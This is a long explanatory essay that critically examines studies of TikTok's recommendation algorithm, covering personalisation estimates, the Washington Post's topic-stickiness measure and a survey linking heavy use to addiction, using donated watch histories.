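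Here are ten invented videos from Lena's feed, with a window of five instead of 50. She follows none of the creators and has saved no favourites.

| Video | Creator | Hashtags | What Lena did | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anna Bakes | #bread | Finished | Explore | Nothing before it |
| 2 | Football Daily | #football | Skipped | Explore | No match |
| 3 | Bread Lab | #bread #sourdough | Finished and liked | Exploit | Shares #bread with video 1, which she finished |
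| 4 | Tom's Cats | #cats | Skipped | Explore | No match |
| 5 | Fan Corner | #football | Skipped | Explore | Shares #football with video 2, but she skipped that |
| 6 | Oven Tips | #sourdough | Watched half | Exploit | Shares #sourdough with video 3, which she liked |
| 7 | Tom's Cats | #cats | Finished | Exploit | Same creator as video 4 |
| 8 | Cellar Jazz | #jazz #berlin | Finished | Explore | No match |
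| 9 | Rye Diary | #sourdough | Watched half | Explore | Video 3 is outside the window, and she neither finished nor liked video 6 |
| 10 | City Flats | #berlin | Skipped | Exploit | Shares #berlin with video 8, which she finished |

Four of the ten are exploit videos. When Lena reaches video 8, the window covers videos 3 to 7. Three of those are exploit videos, so the exploit fraction is 3/5, or 60%. At video 10, the window covers videos 5 to 9 and the fraction is 2/5, or 40%.

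Some of these labels are odd. Video 7 counts as a response to Lena's interests even though she had skipped the same creator's previous video. Video 10 is about flats, and its only link to the jazz video is the city. Video 9 is the fourth baking video in the list but counts as exploration. Widening the window from five videos to 50 would fix that case, but it would also make chance matches more likely.

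Vombatkere and colleagues also gave each video a personalisation score, which measures how unusual its label would be in other people's timelines. They inserted the video at the same position in all m timelines and counted the number, k, in which it would get the same label:

personalisation score = 1 − k/m

If Lena's video 6 would count as exploit in 22 of 220 timelines, it scores 1 − 22/220 = 0.90. If video 8 would count as explore in 198 of them, it scores 0.10.

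### Where the 30% to 50% comes from

On average, a little over half of the videos in the real timelines were exploit recommendations, and this share was fairly steady after the first hundred videos. In the shuffled timelines the share was 20%, even though TikTok had not chosen those videos for those users. Counting every match as personalisation gives the upper figure of 50%, and subtracting the 20% that match by chance gives the lower figure of 30%.

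The subtraction removes slightly too much, because it should count chance matches only among videos that aren't personalised. If p is the personalised share and a fifth of the other videos match by chance, then p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 37.5%. This is still within the published range, but it assumes that the shuffled timelines are a fair measure of chance matches.

Some of the difference between the real and shuffled timelines may reflect where and when people were watching, rather than their past behaviour. Shuffling mixed videos from donors in different countries, whose histories could start more than a year apart. A Nigerian user's real feed might contain many Nigerian hashtags, and a feed from one week will be full of that week's trends. These would produce matches even if the algorithm ignored everything the user had done. TikTok confirms that language and country settings affect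 recommendations, though it gives them less weight than a user's behaviour.

The researchers' second comparison, with five automated accounts, helps a little. Each account was shown a thousand videos on TikTok's website in December 2022 and January 2023. One skipped everything, one watched everything to the end, and one did each at random. The other two also had a 50% chance of liking each video and of following its creator. Because each account saw its videos within a few weeks, its feed had the local and topical similarities that shuffling destroys. The accounts' average exploit fraction was 31%, well below the real users' average.

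But the rules made it hard for some bots to get matches. The bot that skipped everything never liked, finished, saved or followed anything, so a video could count as an exploit recommendation for it only if the creator was repeated. Other bots did like and follow, but those actions may not have registered. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) requested exports for their own test accounts and found that most were missing the likes and follows made through the website. If TikTok already had this problem in 2022, its algorithm may never have received the bots' likes.

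Mosnar and colleagues also tried to repeat the analysis. The link to the original code didn't work, so they wrote their own and ran new test accounts in early 2025. About 36% of the videos matched the accounts' assigned interests, which they regard as similar to the earlier result. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because they searched for a fixed list of hashtags, including #love, #fun and #cute, rather than comparing each video with the user's recent behaviour.

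Vombatkere and colleagues also cite the personalisation scores, which averaged 0.83 for exploit videos and 0.08 for explore videos. They write that because of these scores they can be confident their exploit label reflects real personalisation, but I would expect much the same scores without any personalisation.

In the shuffled timelines, a fifth of the videos counted as exploit by chance, so a random video inserted into other people's timelines would count as exploit in about a fifth of them. A chance match would therefore score about 0.8, and an unmatched video about 0.2. Chance matches would score somewhat lower if most came from popular hashtags, so 0.83 is weak evidence of personalisation.

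The estimate could also be too low, although the problems so far mostly suggest that it is too high. TikTok says it may recommend a video because people with similar interests enjoyed it. If sourdough fans tend to like jazz, Lena's video 8 was a personalised recommendation, even though it shares no hashtag or creator with anything she has watched. Vombatkere and colleagues accept that their method may give only a lower bound in such cases. TikTok also says it deliberately includes some videos that don't seem relevant to a user's interests, but researchers can't tell from an export which of the unmatched videos these are.

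The 30% to 50% figure is best read as a rough measure of how often a feed shows creators and hashtags the user has recently engaged with. The remaining 50% to 70% was not necessarily experimentation.

### Did likes and follows drive personalisation?

To find out what made some feeds more personalised than others, Vombatkere and colleagues compared the 40 users with the highest exploit fractions to the 40 with the lowest.

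| | Lowest exploit fractions | Highest exploit fractions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average exploit fraction | 31% | 74% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from followed accounts | 2% | 30% |

They concluded that following and liking influenced personalisation most, watch time had a moderate effect, and quick skips had little. An earlier experiment with test accounts had reached a similar conclusion.

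The comparison is partly circular, because the definition of an exploit video also includes likes and follows. Suppose any two videos have a 5% chance of sharing a hashtag, and the algorithm doesn't use likes. If a user liked two of the last 50 videos, the next video has about a 10% chance of matching one of them (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10). If another user liked seven, the chance is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). The second user's feed would seem more personalised only because they liked more videos.

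The effect of follows could be even larger. If every video from a followed account counts as exploit, as defined in the paper's text, these videos alone could explain up to 28 of the 43 percentage points between the two groups. Some of these videos may have come from the Following feed, which the exports don't separate from the For You feed.

In the first paper's data, the share of videos from followed accounts stayed at about 10%, even though donors followed almost nine times as many accounts after 120 active days as on the first day. This also suggests that follows don't drive the feed, though following someone could still affect which other videos TikTok recommends.

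A like may also come after TikTok has already started showing someone similar videos. Suppose Lena finishes four sourdough videos, TikTok shows her more, and she likes the fifth. The sixth now matches a video she liked, although TikTok may have chosen it because she finished the earlier ones. People also like videos for social reasons. Donors liked videos from followed accounts more often than other videos but finished them less often. Roesner suggests that people may be supporting friends whose videos don't interest them much.

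Mosnar and colleagues found in experiments with test accounts that watching had the strongest effect, but their missing likes and follows make the comparison uncertain. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which used the phone app, found that the feed responded to both explicit and implicit signals.

### Analysing the videos themselves

Hashtags are a crude guide to what a video is about. Creators leave them out, misspell them or add popular ones that don't fit. Masood and colleagues give the example of two videos tagged #reddye, one about colouring hair and the other about food dye. Vombatkere and colleagues' method would match these two videos, but would fail to match two videos about hair dye that shared no hashtags.

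Masood and colleagues compared the pictures and sound instead, in the same 100 donated histories that *SILC* used. They ran 2.65 million videos through Video-LLaMA, an openly available AI model that analyses video and sound. The model represents each video as a long list of numbers, which they reduced to 100 numbers. Videos with similar content should have similar numbers, so the distance between two lists measures how different the videos are. They then used a standard clustering method to sort the videos into 100 groups, such as pets, street interviews and make-up tutorials. Twelve groups had no clear theme.

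To test the groups, the researchers showed 22 people two pairs of videos at a time, one pair from the same group and one from different groups. The participants picked the matching pair 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The groups therefore match what people see as similar reasonably well, though most of the participants were students at one university.

On an average day, a user's feed included videos from about 52 of the 100 groups, but the user spent half of their viewing time on five. On average, four of those five had not been in the top five the day before. Over about six months, a user's top five groups took up only 22% of viewing time.

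Some of this turnover would occur by chance. If 300 videos a day fell at random into 50 equally common groups, the five largest groups on any day would hold about 17% of the videos, although any five groups would hold 10% in the long run. The difference that Masood and colleagues found is much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Their result suggests that a feed can be narrow on one day and varied over several months. A window of 50 videos is about half a day's viewing for the median donor in the 2022 dataset, so it mainly captures the narrow range of a single day.

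Masood and colleagues also tested the common belief that liking a video immediately brings similar videos. For about 83,000 likes, they compared the liked video with those just before and after it. The earlier videos were more similar to the liked one than the later videos were, the opposite of what we would expect if the belief were right. The average difference in distance from the liked video was 4.6 with ten videos on each side, and only 0.35 with 100 on each side. For scale, two gaming videos in the paper are 28 apart, and a gaming video and a concert video are about 58 apart.

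This supports the suspicion that people often like videos on topics their feed is already showing them. A run of similar videos may make people more likely to like one, or TikTok may switch topics after a like to keep the feed varied. The comparison doesn't show that likes have no effect, because nobody knows what the feed would have contained without them. TikTok also loads videos in advance, so it had probably chosen several of the next ten before the user liked the video. A like could also affect recommendations days later, which a comparison of neighbouring videos would miss.

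Knowing a video's content only modestly improved predictions of how a user would react to it. Masood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, which happened about half the time. The model was right in 69.6% of cases with information about the content and 66.5% without it.

They did not calculate an exploit fraction, so their study does not confirm or replace the 30% to 50% figure. Other researchers have also used AI models to identify what videos are about. Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *ClipMind*, studied recommendations about war and mental health and found no evidence that TikTok led users to increasingly extreme content. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had a language model sort videos by topic from their descriptions and transcripts.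 They found that TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for test accounts interested in cooking than for those interested in vaccines or climate change.

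## Which topics stay in a feed: The Washington Post's TikTok study

The Washington Post asked its readers for their TikTok histories, and about 1,100 users in the United States sent them in. The team behind the 2022 dataset had instead paid donors in many countries. In late 2025, the newspaper published two investigations based on its readers' histories. The first, *How TikTok keeps its users scrolling for hours a day* by Gilbert, Sima and colleagues (2025), appeared in October and examined how people's use of the app changed over several months. For the second, published in December, Jeremy Merrill, Tatum Hunter, Joe Fox and Leslie Shapiro compared topics and concluded that videos about mental health were harder to get out of a feed than videos about cats, politics or Taylor Swift. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran this investigation, as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*

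Earlier journalism about TikTok's algorithm relied on small samples of users or on test accounts, according to the project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*. The Post wanted to see what happened to real people.

### 1,100, 800 or 900 participants

Descriptions of the project give different numbers of participants, apparently because the Post collected more histories than it analysed. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Spending hours on TikTok?*, mentions both 1,100 histories, covering six months of 2024 and roughly 15 million videos, and a sample of 800 readers. Gilbert and colleagues report a sample of more than 800, and the December article reports nearly 900. Tech Nuggets with Technology's *An analysis of 800 US adults' TikTok feeds* (2024) lists an earlier analysis of political videos, published the day before the presidential election.

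The numbers are probably smaller because some histories were unsuitable for a particular analysis. Measuring change over five months requires a long and fairly continuous history. The December analysis needed only 50 videos on either side of a given video, which would explain why it included more people. If the October analysis did leave out short or patchy histories, it also left out many people who had lost interest in TikTok.

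### Did TikTok make people watch more?

On average, 10% of the videos in the histories came from accounts the user followed, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). Zannettou and colleagues had found almost the same share, 10.3%, among a very different group of donors, so the figure is probably reliable. But iPhone in Canada attributes the other 90% to the algorithm's suggestions, which overstates the algorithm's share because some of those videos will have been search results, advertisements or links from friends. The histories don't label these separately.

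The same article reports that many participants' daily viewing time roughly doubled over six months. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025), a summary for parents, gives more detailed figures, which show that the doubling happened among light users.

| | Light users at the start | Light users after five months | Heavy users at the start | Heavy users after five months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
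| Viewing per day | 32 minutes | 71 minutes | About 4 hours | About 4 hours |
| Times they opened the app per day | 4 | 8 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Time between swipes | 15.1 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Together, the averages imply that a typical light user went from watching about 127 videos a day to about 330. This would fit TikTok getting better at holding people's attention as it learns about them. But the Post had no comparison group, so it can't show that TikTok caused the increase. All the participants were still interested enough in TikTok to request their data. The histories also come from an election year, when Americans may have had more reason to open the app.

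The timing of the increase is another reason for doubt. Light users' viewing rose from 32 to 45 minutes in the first week of the data, a third of the five-month increase. Karnam and colleagues found that TikTok's exports generally include only about six months of watch history, so for people who had joined earlier, that week was simply where the export began. There is no obvious reason why an algorithm that already had two years of data on someone would become 40% more compelling that week.

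The jump could be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose a woman watches for 30 minutes a day in some weeks and 90 in others, and this pattern never changes. If the Post classed people as light users based on their viewing at the start, it would have counted her as one only if her history began in a 30-minute week, and her viewing would then have seemed to grow. Heavy users' viewing should have fallen for the same reason, but it stayed level, so there may also have been a real increase. Sorting people by their average over the whole period would have avoided most of this problem.

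A stronger design would include a period without TikTok. *We've Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There's Proof*, from the University of Washington Foster School of Business, describes a study by Uttara Ananthakrishnan and Saharsh Agarwal, who used phone records from nearly 7,000 Americans before and after they installed the app. Among the heaviest tenth of users, who spent more than 30 minutes a day on TikTok, total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week. The longest daily period with the screen off, which the researchers used as a stand-in for sleep, shrank by about 35 minutes a week.

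People still chose when to install TikTok, and some may have done so because they had more free time. At least some of the records date from 2020, when many people had more free time because of the pandemic. But heavy use of Netflix after installation had no measurable effect on sleep, which makes free time a less convincing explanation. The study examines the effect of having TikTok at all, so it doesn't show whether a feed becomes harder to leave as it becomes more personal.

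TikTok responded to the October article by pointing to its screen-time limits and feed filters, but did not comment directly on the findings. Soon afterwards, it added a "Time and Well-being" section to the app where users can track their screen time.

### How the Post measured stickiness

For the December article, the Post downloaded 14.8 million videos and sorted them into topics using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. It called a topic "sticky" if watching one video on it tended to bring more videos on that topic, and skipping one did little to reduce them.

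To measure this, the Post went through each user's history and compared the feed before and after each video on a topic:

change = videos on the topic among the next 50 − videos on the topic among the previous 50

The Post then averaged the changes separately for videos users had watched at least 90% of and for videos they had skipped. It presumably inferred viewing time from the gaps between timestamps, as the academic studies did.

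The invented feed below has 20 videos, six of them about mental health. The example compares four videos on each side instead of 50 to keep it short.

| Place in the feed | What the user did | Mental health videos among the 4 before | Mental health videos among the 4 after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Watched | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 7 | Watched | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 8 | Skipped | 2 | 2 | 0 |
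| 9 | Skipped | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 12 | Skipped | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | Skipped | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average change is +2 for the watched videos and −1 for the skipped ones. Dividing the average rise by the average fall gives two skips to undo one watch. The article doesn't spell out this division, but it is the natural way to calculate the number of skips.

In the real histories, it took 2.2 skips to offset watching one mental health video, and 1.3 to offset one about cats or politics. Skincare was also stickier than politics or Taylor Swift, according to InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?*

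TikTok's spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The article gives no further details of the objection. TikTok may have meant that its system uses many more signals than watching and skipping. That is true, but a simple measure can still detect a real pattern.

### Why the ratio may say little about TikTok

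A more basic problem with the measure is that the changes for all the videos on a topic in a history must add up to zero. Whenever two mental health videos are within 50 places of each other, the later one adds one to the earlier one's "after" count, and the earlier one adds one to the later one's "before" count. These cancel out when the changes are added together. In the example, 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

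If every video counts as either watched or skipped, the total rise around the watched videos must therefore equal the total fall around the skipped ones. Dividing each total by the number of videos in its group gives:

skips per watch = average rise ÷ average fall = number of videos skipped ÷ number of videos watched

The user in the example skipped four videos and watched two, so the ratio between the rise and the fall had to be two. Placing the six videos elsewhere in the feed might have made the rise and fall larger or smaller, but it would not have changed the ratio.

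On this reading, the figure of 2.2 means only that people skipped 2.2 mental health videos for every one they watched, so they watched about 31% of them. The figure of 1.3 means that they watched about 43% of the videos about cats or politics, which is close to the 45% of all videos that Zannettou and colleagues' donors watched to the end. Even if TikTok treated every topic alike, mental health videos would seem stickier if people finished a smaller share of them, which could happen simply because the videos were longer.

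The calculation depends on details that the article's method note doesn't specify. If the Post counted partly watched videos as neither watched nor skipped, the rises and falls in the two remaining groups would no longer have to balance. The ratio would also change somewhat if the Post averaged each user's results before combining them. But unless the Post used a quite different calculation, much of the gap between 2.2 and 1.3 could reflect how often people finish videos on each topic.

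The average rise and fall would be more useful than the ratio, because their size depends on what TikTok showed people. A rise of 2 and a fall of 1 give a ratio of 2, but so do a rise of 0.2 and a fall of 0.1. With the smaller numbers, the feed hardly changes whatever the user does.

The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made people more likely to get mental health videos. The changes don't have to cancel out here, because the finding compares two different topics. But a video about a break-up that mentions anxiety could count towards both topics.

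### Changing interests and missing searches

Even a large rise after watched videos would not show that watching caused it, because people's interests come in bursts. Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, told the Post that he started watching videos about autism after learning that several of his friends were autistic, and later wanted his old feed back. Someone in his position would watch autism videos early in the burst, when more are coming, and skip them towards the end, when they are becoming rarer. The measure would give the same result if the feed responded to his searches and ignored everything he watched or skipped. An earlier Post analysis raised a similar problem when it found that men and women saw different political videos. In NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?*, the computer scientist Damon McCoy said that one of the big questions was how much of this difference came from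 the algorithms and how much from what people wanted.

Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without any change of interest. Suppose someone normally gets about five mental health videos in every 50, but by chance gets eight. She tires of them and skips the next one. The following 50 videos will probably contain about five again, and this will count as a fall of three after a skip. The Post could have reduced the problem by comparing watched and skipped videos that were preceded by the same number of mental health videos.

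A watch history also leaves out other actions that could change a feed. TikTok lists searches and follows in separate parts of the export, but the Post's note mentions only watch histories. Someone who searches for "ADHD test" after talking to a doctor may finish the next ADHD video she sees and also get more of them because of the search. Exports don't record uses of the "Not Interested" button, which other researchers have tested in experiments.

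Test accounts can avoid some of these problems, because their interests don't change unless researchers change them. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, each account searched for phrases such as "depression help" or "I feel depressed and lonely". It then scrolled through 40 videos a day, while an AI model classified each video as about mental health or not. Some accounts watched the mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos, some skipped them and watched other videos for longer, and some watched every video for about seven seconds.

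Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them, 11% to 13% for those that skipped them, and 16% to 20% for those that treated all videos alike. The researchers controlled what the accounts did, so this is much better evidence that TikTok responds to watching and skipping. It doesn't show that mental health stays in a feed more than other topics do, because the researchers didn't test any others.

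Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect, since even accounts that avoided mental health videos kept getting some. But every account made such a search, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 11% to 20% a new user would have seen without one.

### Keywords, cut-offs and volunteers

Keywords can misclassify videos or miss them. A search for "depression" could find a history lesson about the 1930s, and no keyword will find a cat video that contains no words. Transcripts can also be hard to get. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) had them for only 40,264 of the 176,252 videos its test accounts watched. The Post may have left out fewer videos, since it also used on-screen text and had the videos themselves.

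If the Post missed videos at random, the rise and fall would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay about the same. A bias towards certain kinds of video would matter more. Searching transcripts for keywords works best for videos in which someone talks, and people may finish fewer of those than short clips without speech. More advanced tools make mistakes too. Jamie and colleagues' AI model used captions, hashtags, on-screen text and images, but when they compared 100 of its labels with a person's, its F1 score for recognising mental health videos was only 77%. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that belong to the topic with the share of the topic's videos that the model flagged.

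The 90% cut-off is also rather crude. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching more of a video had a stronger effect on later recommendations, although playing it twice had little more effect than playing it once. If the Post counted everything under 90% as skipped, it treated someone who watched 80% of a video the same as someone who swiped it away after a second, even though the first person was probably more interested.

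Heavy viewers also count for more in the results, because the Post averaged over videos. About one in every eleven videos shown to Amy Russell, a 35-year-old participant, was about mental health. Someone with her feed who watched 300 videos a day would add about 27 mental health videos to the data each day, while someone who watched 90 and got one in every 50 would add fewer than two. The participants were Post readers who volunteered, so people annoyed by their feeds may have been more likely to take part.

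### Harm and intent

A topic that stays in a feed can help or harm the viewer, and the stickiness measure doesn't distinguish between the two. Russell learned about ADHD from TikTok for two years before seeing a doctor, who diagnosed her with it. She says the diagnosis and medication changed her life for the better, but she now can't get rid of the videos, which have become stranger and less trustworthy. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that videos about her symptoms made them worse, and that she had to stop using the app for a while.

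Judging whether the videos did harm would require knowing what they contained and how people felt afterwards. The Post cites a 2022 review of 100 popular TikTok videos about ADHD. The reviewers judged 52% misleading and 21% useful, and classed the other 27% as personal experience. But the Post's readers didn't necessarily see those videos. Among Jamie and colleagues' accounts that watched mental health videos, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had searched with expressions of distress got more potentially harmful ones. Their AI model was less accurate at telling these two kinds apart (F1 scores of about 64%) than at recognising the topic.

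The histories are even less informative about why TikTok shows people these videos. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, suggested to the Post that people who see a lot of mental health content may spend more time or money on the app, but that the effect could also be entirely unintentional. Edelson, who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that users want to engage with the topic only sometimes. If so, they would skip many mental health videos for each one they watched, which would fit how the measure is calculated, and TikTok would not have had to favour the topic.

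Evidence of what a company intended has to come from its own records. The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* describes a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg had reported on. TikTok had changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the changes from about 10% of users to serve as a control group. The document therefore shows that TikTok knew repetition could be a problem and deliberately left some users without the protection. Those users could not have learned this from their exports, which don't list the experiments TikTok has included them in.

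## Heavy use: TikTok histories matched with an addiction survey

A watch history shows roughly how long someone spent on TikTok, but not whether they were trying to stop. Cai Yang and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about signs of addiction and asked them to donate their data exports. Their paper, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, classed 27% of the participants as highly likely to be addicted. Only 107 of the 1,590 provided usable histories, and these donors differed from the rest in ways that matter for the results.

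### What the questionnaire measured

Yang and colleagues recruited regular TikTok users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area through Prolific. They adapted the 2012 Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale. Participants rated its six statements from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

| Sign | Statement, in short | Participants who answered 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
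| Mood modification | I use TikTok to forget about personal problems | 68% |
| Tolerance | I feel an urge to use it more and more | 49% |
| Salience | I spend a lot of time thinking about it or planning to use it | 38% |
| Relapse | I have tried to cut down without success | 27% |
| Conflict | I have used it so much that it harmed my job or studies | 21% |
| Withdrawal | I become restless or troubled if I can't use it | 12% |

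A participant's addiction score was the number of statements they rated 3 or more. People with a score of four or more went into the "highly likely addicted" group, those with two or three into a moderate group, and the rest into a low group. Anyone who agreed with the separate statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok" also went into the "highly likely addicted" group.

The top group had 436 members, 78 of whom were there only because they called themselves addicted. Without them, the group would have been 22.5% of participants instead of 27%. The cut-off matters even more, since 11% of participants would have qualified if the scale had required five signs, and under 5% if it had required all six. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 39% were in the top group.

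The paper defines behavioural addiction by the harm it causes, not the amount of use, but someone can be in the top group even if TikTok has never affected her work. She qualifies if she sometimes thinks about TikTok, sometimes wants more of it, sometimes uses it to forget her problems and has sometimes failed to cut down. Only the conflict statement is directly about harm to someone's life, and fewer people reported such harm (21%) than were in the top group (27%).

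The scale is therefore a screening tool, not a diagnosis. A clinician would also ask how badly TikTok was disrupting the person's life, for how long, and whether something else, such as depression, explained the answers better. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual that the paper cites, recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction but not social media use. The six answers tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.82), but that doesn't show that they measure addiction.

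People's own opinions don't establish whether they are addicted either. About 45% of those who scored four or more did not agree that they were addicted. People can also overestimate their addiction, according to a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* that Ahene covers in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds*.

### From 1,590 people to 107 histories

Yang and colleagues invited everyone who had taken the survey to donate their TikTok data, offering $5 for a watch history and up to $16 for the full set. Of the 430 people who signed up, 187 came back with their data. The system rejected 48 of them because their histories covered fewer than 90 days, and 32 because their files were in the wrong format, such as plain text instead of JSON. That left 107 donors, 92 of them in the United States.

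Their histories listed 4,231,317 views of about 2.8 million different videos. The researchers obtained metadata for 88% of these videos, a higher share than in the *SILC* sample. They estimated viewing times using the method of Zannettou and colleagues, which now gave a session cutoff of 181 seconds without a new video instead of 105. Three of the researchers also recorded their screens during about ten minutes of viewing, and their exports listed every video.

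The 90-day rule probably made the groups look more alike than they are. It excluded people who open TikTok once or twice a week, most of whom would presumably have been in the low group, so the low-group donors who remained were unusually regular users. The rule may also be impractical now. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, a later study of a German online panel, reports that TikTok typically provides only three months of watch history. A user with such a short history would fail the test after missing a few days.

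### How the groups used TikTok

Contrary to their expectations, the researchers did not find that people in the top group had longer sessions, interacted less with videos or watched more cheerful ones.

| Average per donor | Top group (39) | Moderate group (33) | Low group (35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing per day | 87 minutes | 62 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time between sessions | 4.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 9.1 hours |
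| Length of a session | 8.6 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Videos per session | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| Share of viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 44% | 50% | 51% |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Videos liked, shared or saved | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Videos with a positive description | 33% | 33% | 31% |

The top group watched more because they came back more often, and their visits were about as long as everyone else's. Yang and colleagues regard this as a sign of compulsion. It could be, but a person with many short breaks at work would show the same pattern.

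The differences in daily viewing and in the time between sessions are the most reliable (p < 0.01). The top group's later hours are less certain (p < 0.05), because the paper compares three pairs of groups on about eleven measures, and one or two results at that level would be expected by chance.

The groups also overlapped a lot. At least 11 of the 39 people in the top group watched less per day than the low group's average, and at least 6 of the 35 in the low group watched more than the top group's average.

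Part of the link could be circular, because agreeing with some survey statements suggests heavy use. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing everyone's answer on conflict to "very rarely" and sorting people again, then doing the same for salience and for relapse. The differences in viewing time and in the gap between sessions remained each time. They did not report a similar test for the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok", although people may well agree with it because they know how long they spend on the app.

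### Predicting the survey result from the logs

A group average says little about any one person, so the researchers trained a small neural network to pick out the top group. It used four measures: daily viewing time, videos per session, time between sessions and the share of videos with positive descriptions. They trained it on 90% of the donors, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until it had classified everyone. The paper gives the results as rates, which correspond to these numbers of people:

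| Information the model used | Top group correctly identified (of 39) | Others wrongly flagged (of 68) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing time only | 16 | 12 |
| All four measures from the logs | 18 | 9 |
| Three survey answers about TikTok use | 19 | 12 |
| Logs and survey answers together | 25 | 10 |

With the logs alone, the model missed more than half of the top group. Its F1 score for that group was 0.55, compared with 0.53 for simply flagging all 107 donors. The 0.55 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose most of the measures after seeing which ones differed between the groups in the same 107 people.

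Three survey questions worked about as well as months of records: how often people used TikTok, how many hours a day they spent on it, and how often they checked it in the first half hour after waking. Combining the answers with the records worked better than using either alone. About 40% of donors gave a daily viewing time that didn't match their history, and almost all of them overestimated it, so the answers can't just have been an accurate copy of the logs.

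Yang and colleagues conclude that viewing time is not enough to identify addiction. They suspect that the missing information is social, because hours spent making dance videos with friends may be less of a problem than hours spent avoiding people. In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, a study of another short-video service, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) similarly found that frequency of use did not fully correspond to addiction.

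### Which way the link runs

Yang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't see whether the distress or the heavy use came first. The most natural reading of their results is that heavy use of TikTok makes people feel addicted, but unhappy people may also turn to TikTok for distraction. In the survey, 68% of participants said they used it at least sometimes to forget their problems.

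Repeated surveys help a little in working out what causes what. PsyPost's *How social anxiety and screen time comparison fuel digital addiction* (2026) describes a study that surveyed young adults twice, about three months apart. A model in which anxiety led to comparison with others and then to addictive use fitted the answers better than the reverse. This doesn't prove that anxiety leads to addictive use, and both directions could be true at once.

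A third factor could also explain both the heavy use and the survey answers. Insomnia, for example, would give someone more hours to fill at night and more reason to feel bad. Age could be another factor, since 44% of donors in the top group were under 25, compared with 20% in the low group. Young people may use TikTok more and be readier to describe themselves as addicted, and the paper's comparisons of viewing time did not adjust for age.

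These findings don't show how much of the effect is due to the algorithm, because everyone in the study had a personalised feed and there was no comparison group. Wang and colleagues found that addicted users watched a narrower range of content, but that could be because the algorithm narrowed their feeds or because they had narrower interests to begin with. Growth in viewing time, like that among The Washington Post's readers, could also be due to other things in a person's life. To measure the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to give a random set of users a less personalised feed and survey both groups before and after.

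### Who donates, and who doesn't

Only 7% of the people Yang and colleagues surveyed ended up in the analysis. Typically, no more than 25% of people donate their data when researchers ask at the end of a survey, according to *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025).

A low rate does harm only if donors differ from non-donors in whatever the study measures. For an average, such as minutes of viewing per day, the error is:

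bias = share who did not donate × (donors' average − non-donors' average)

When 93% do not donate, an estimate based only on donors is off by almost the whole difference between donors and non-donors. If donors watched for 67 minutes a day and everyone else for 55, the estimate would be about 11 minutes too high.

The survey shows part of the difference between donors and other respondents. About 9% of the top group donated, compared with 5% of the low group, so the top group made up 27% of the survey but 36% of the donors. The donors were similar to the full survey in gender and age. Half were women, compared with 49% in the survey, and 27% were under 25, compared with 23%. Checking only age and gender would therefore have missed the top group's overrepresentation.

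Other studies have compared donors with a wider group more directly. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, asked 2,039 members of a German online panel and 345 students for data exports from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. In the panel, the share of people with strong technical skills was 14 percentage points higher among donors than in the full survey. The share of frequent YouTube users was also 10 points higher, while the share of people with strong privacy concerns was 10 points lower. Donors leaned further left in both samples.

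The results were more encouraging in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024), a study of 913 German Facebook users in which donors and non-donors reported using Facebook about equally often. But the study included only people who used it at least several times a month, which left less room for a difference. People who distrusted Facebook were more likely to complete the donation, perhaps to find out what the company knew about them.

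| People asked | Said they were willing | Donated |
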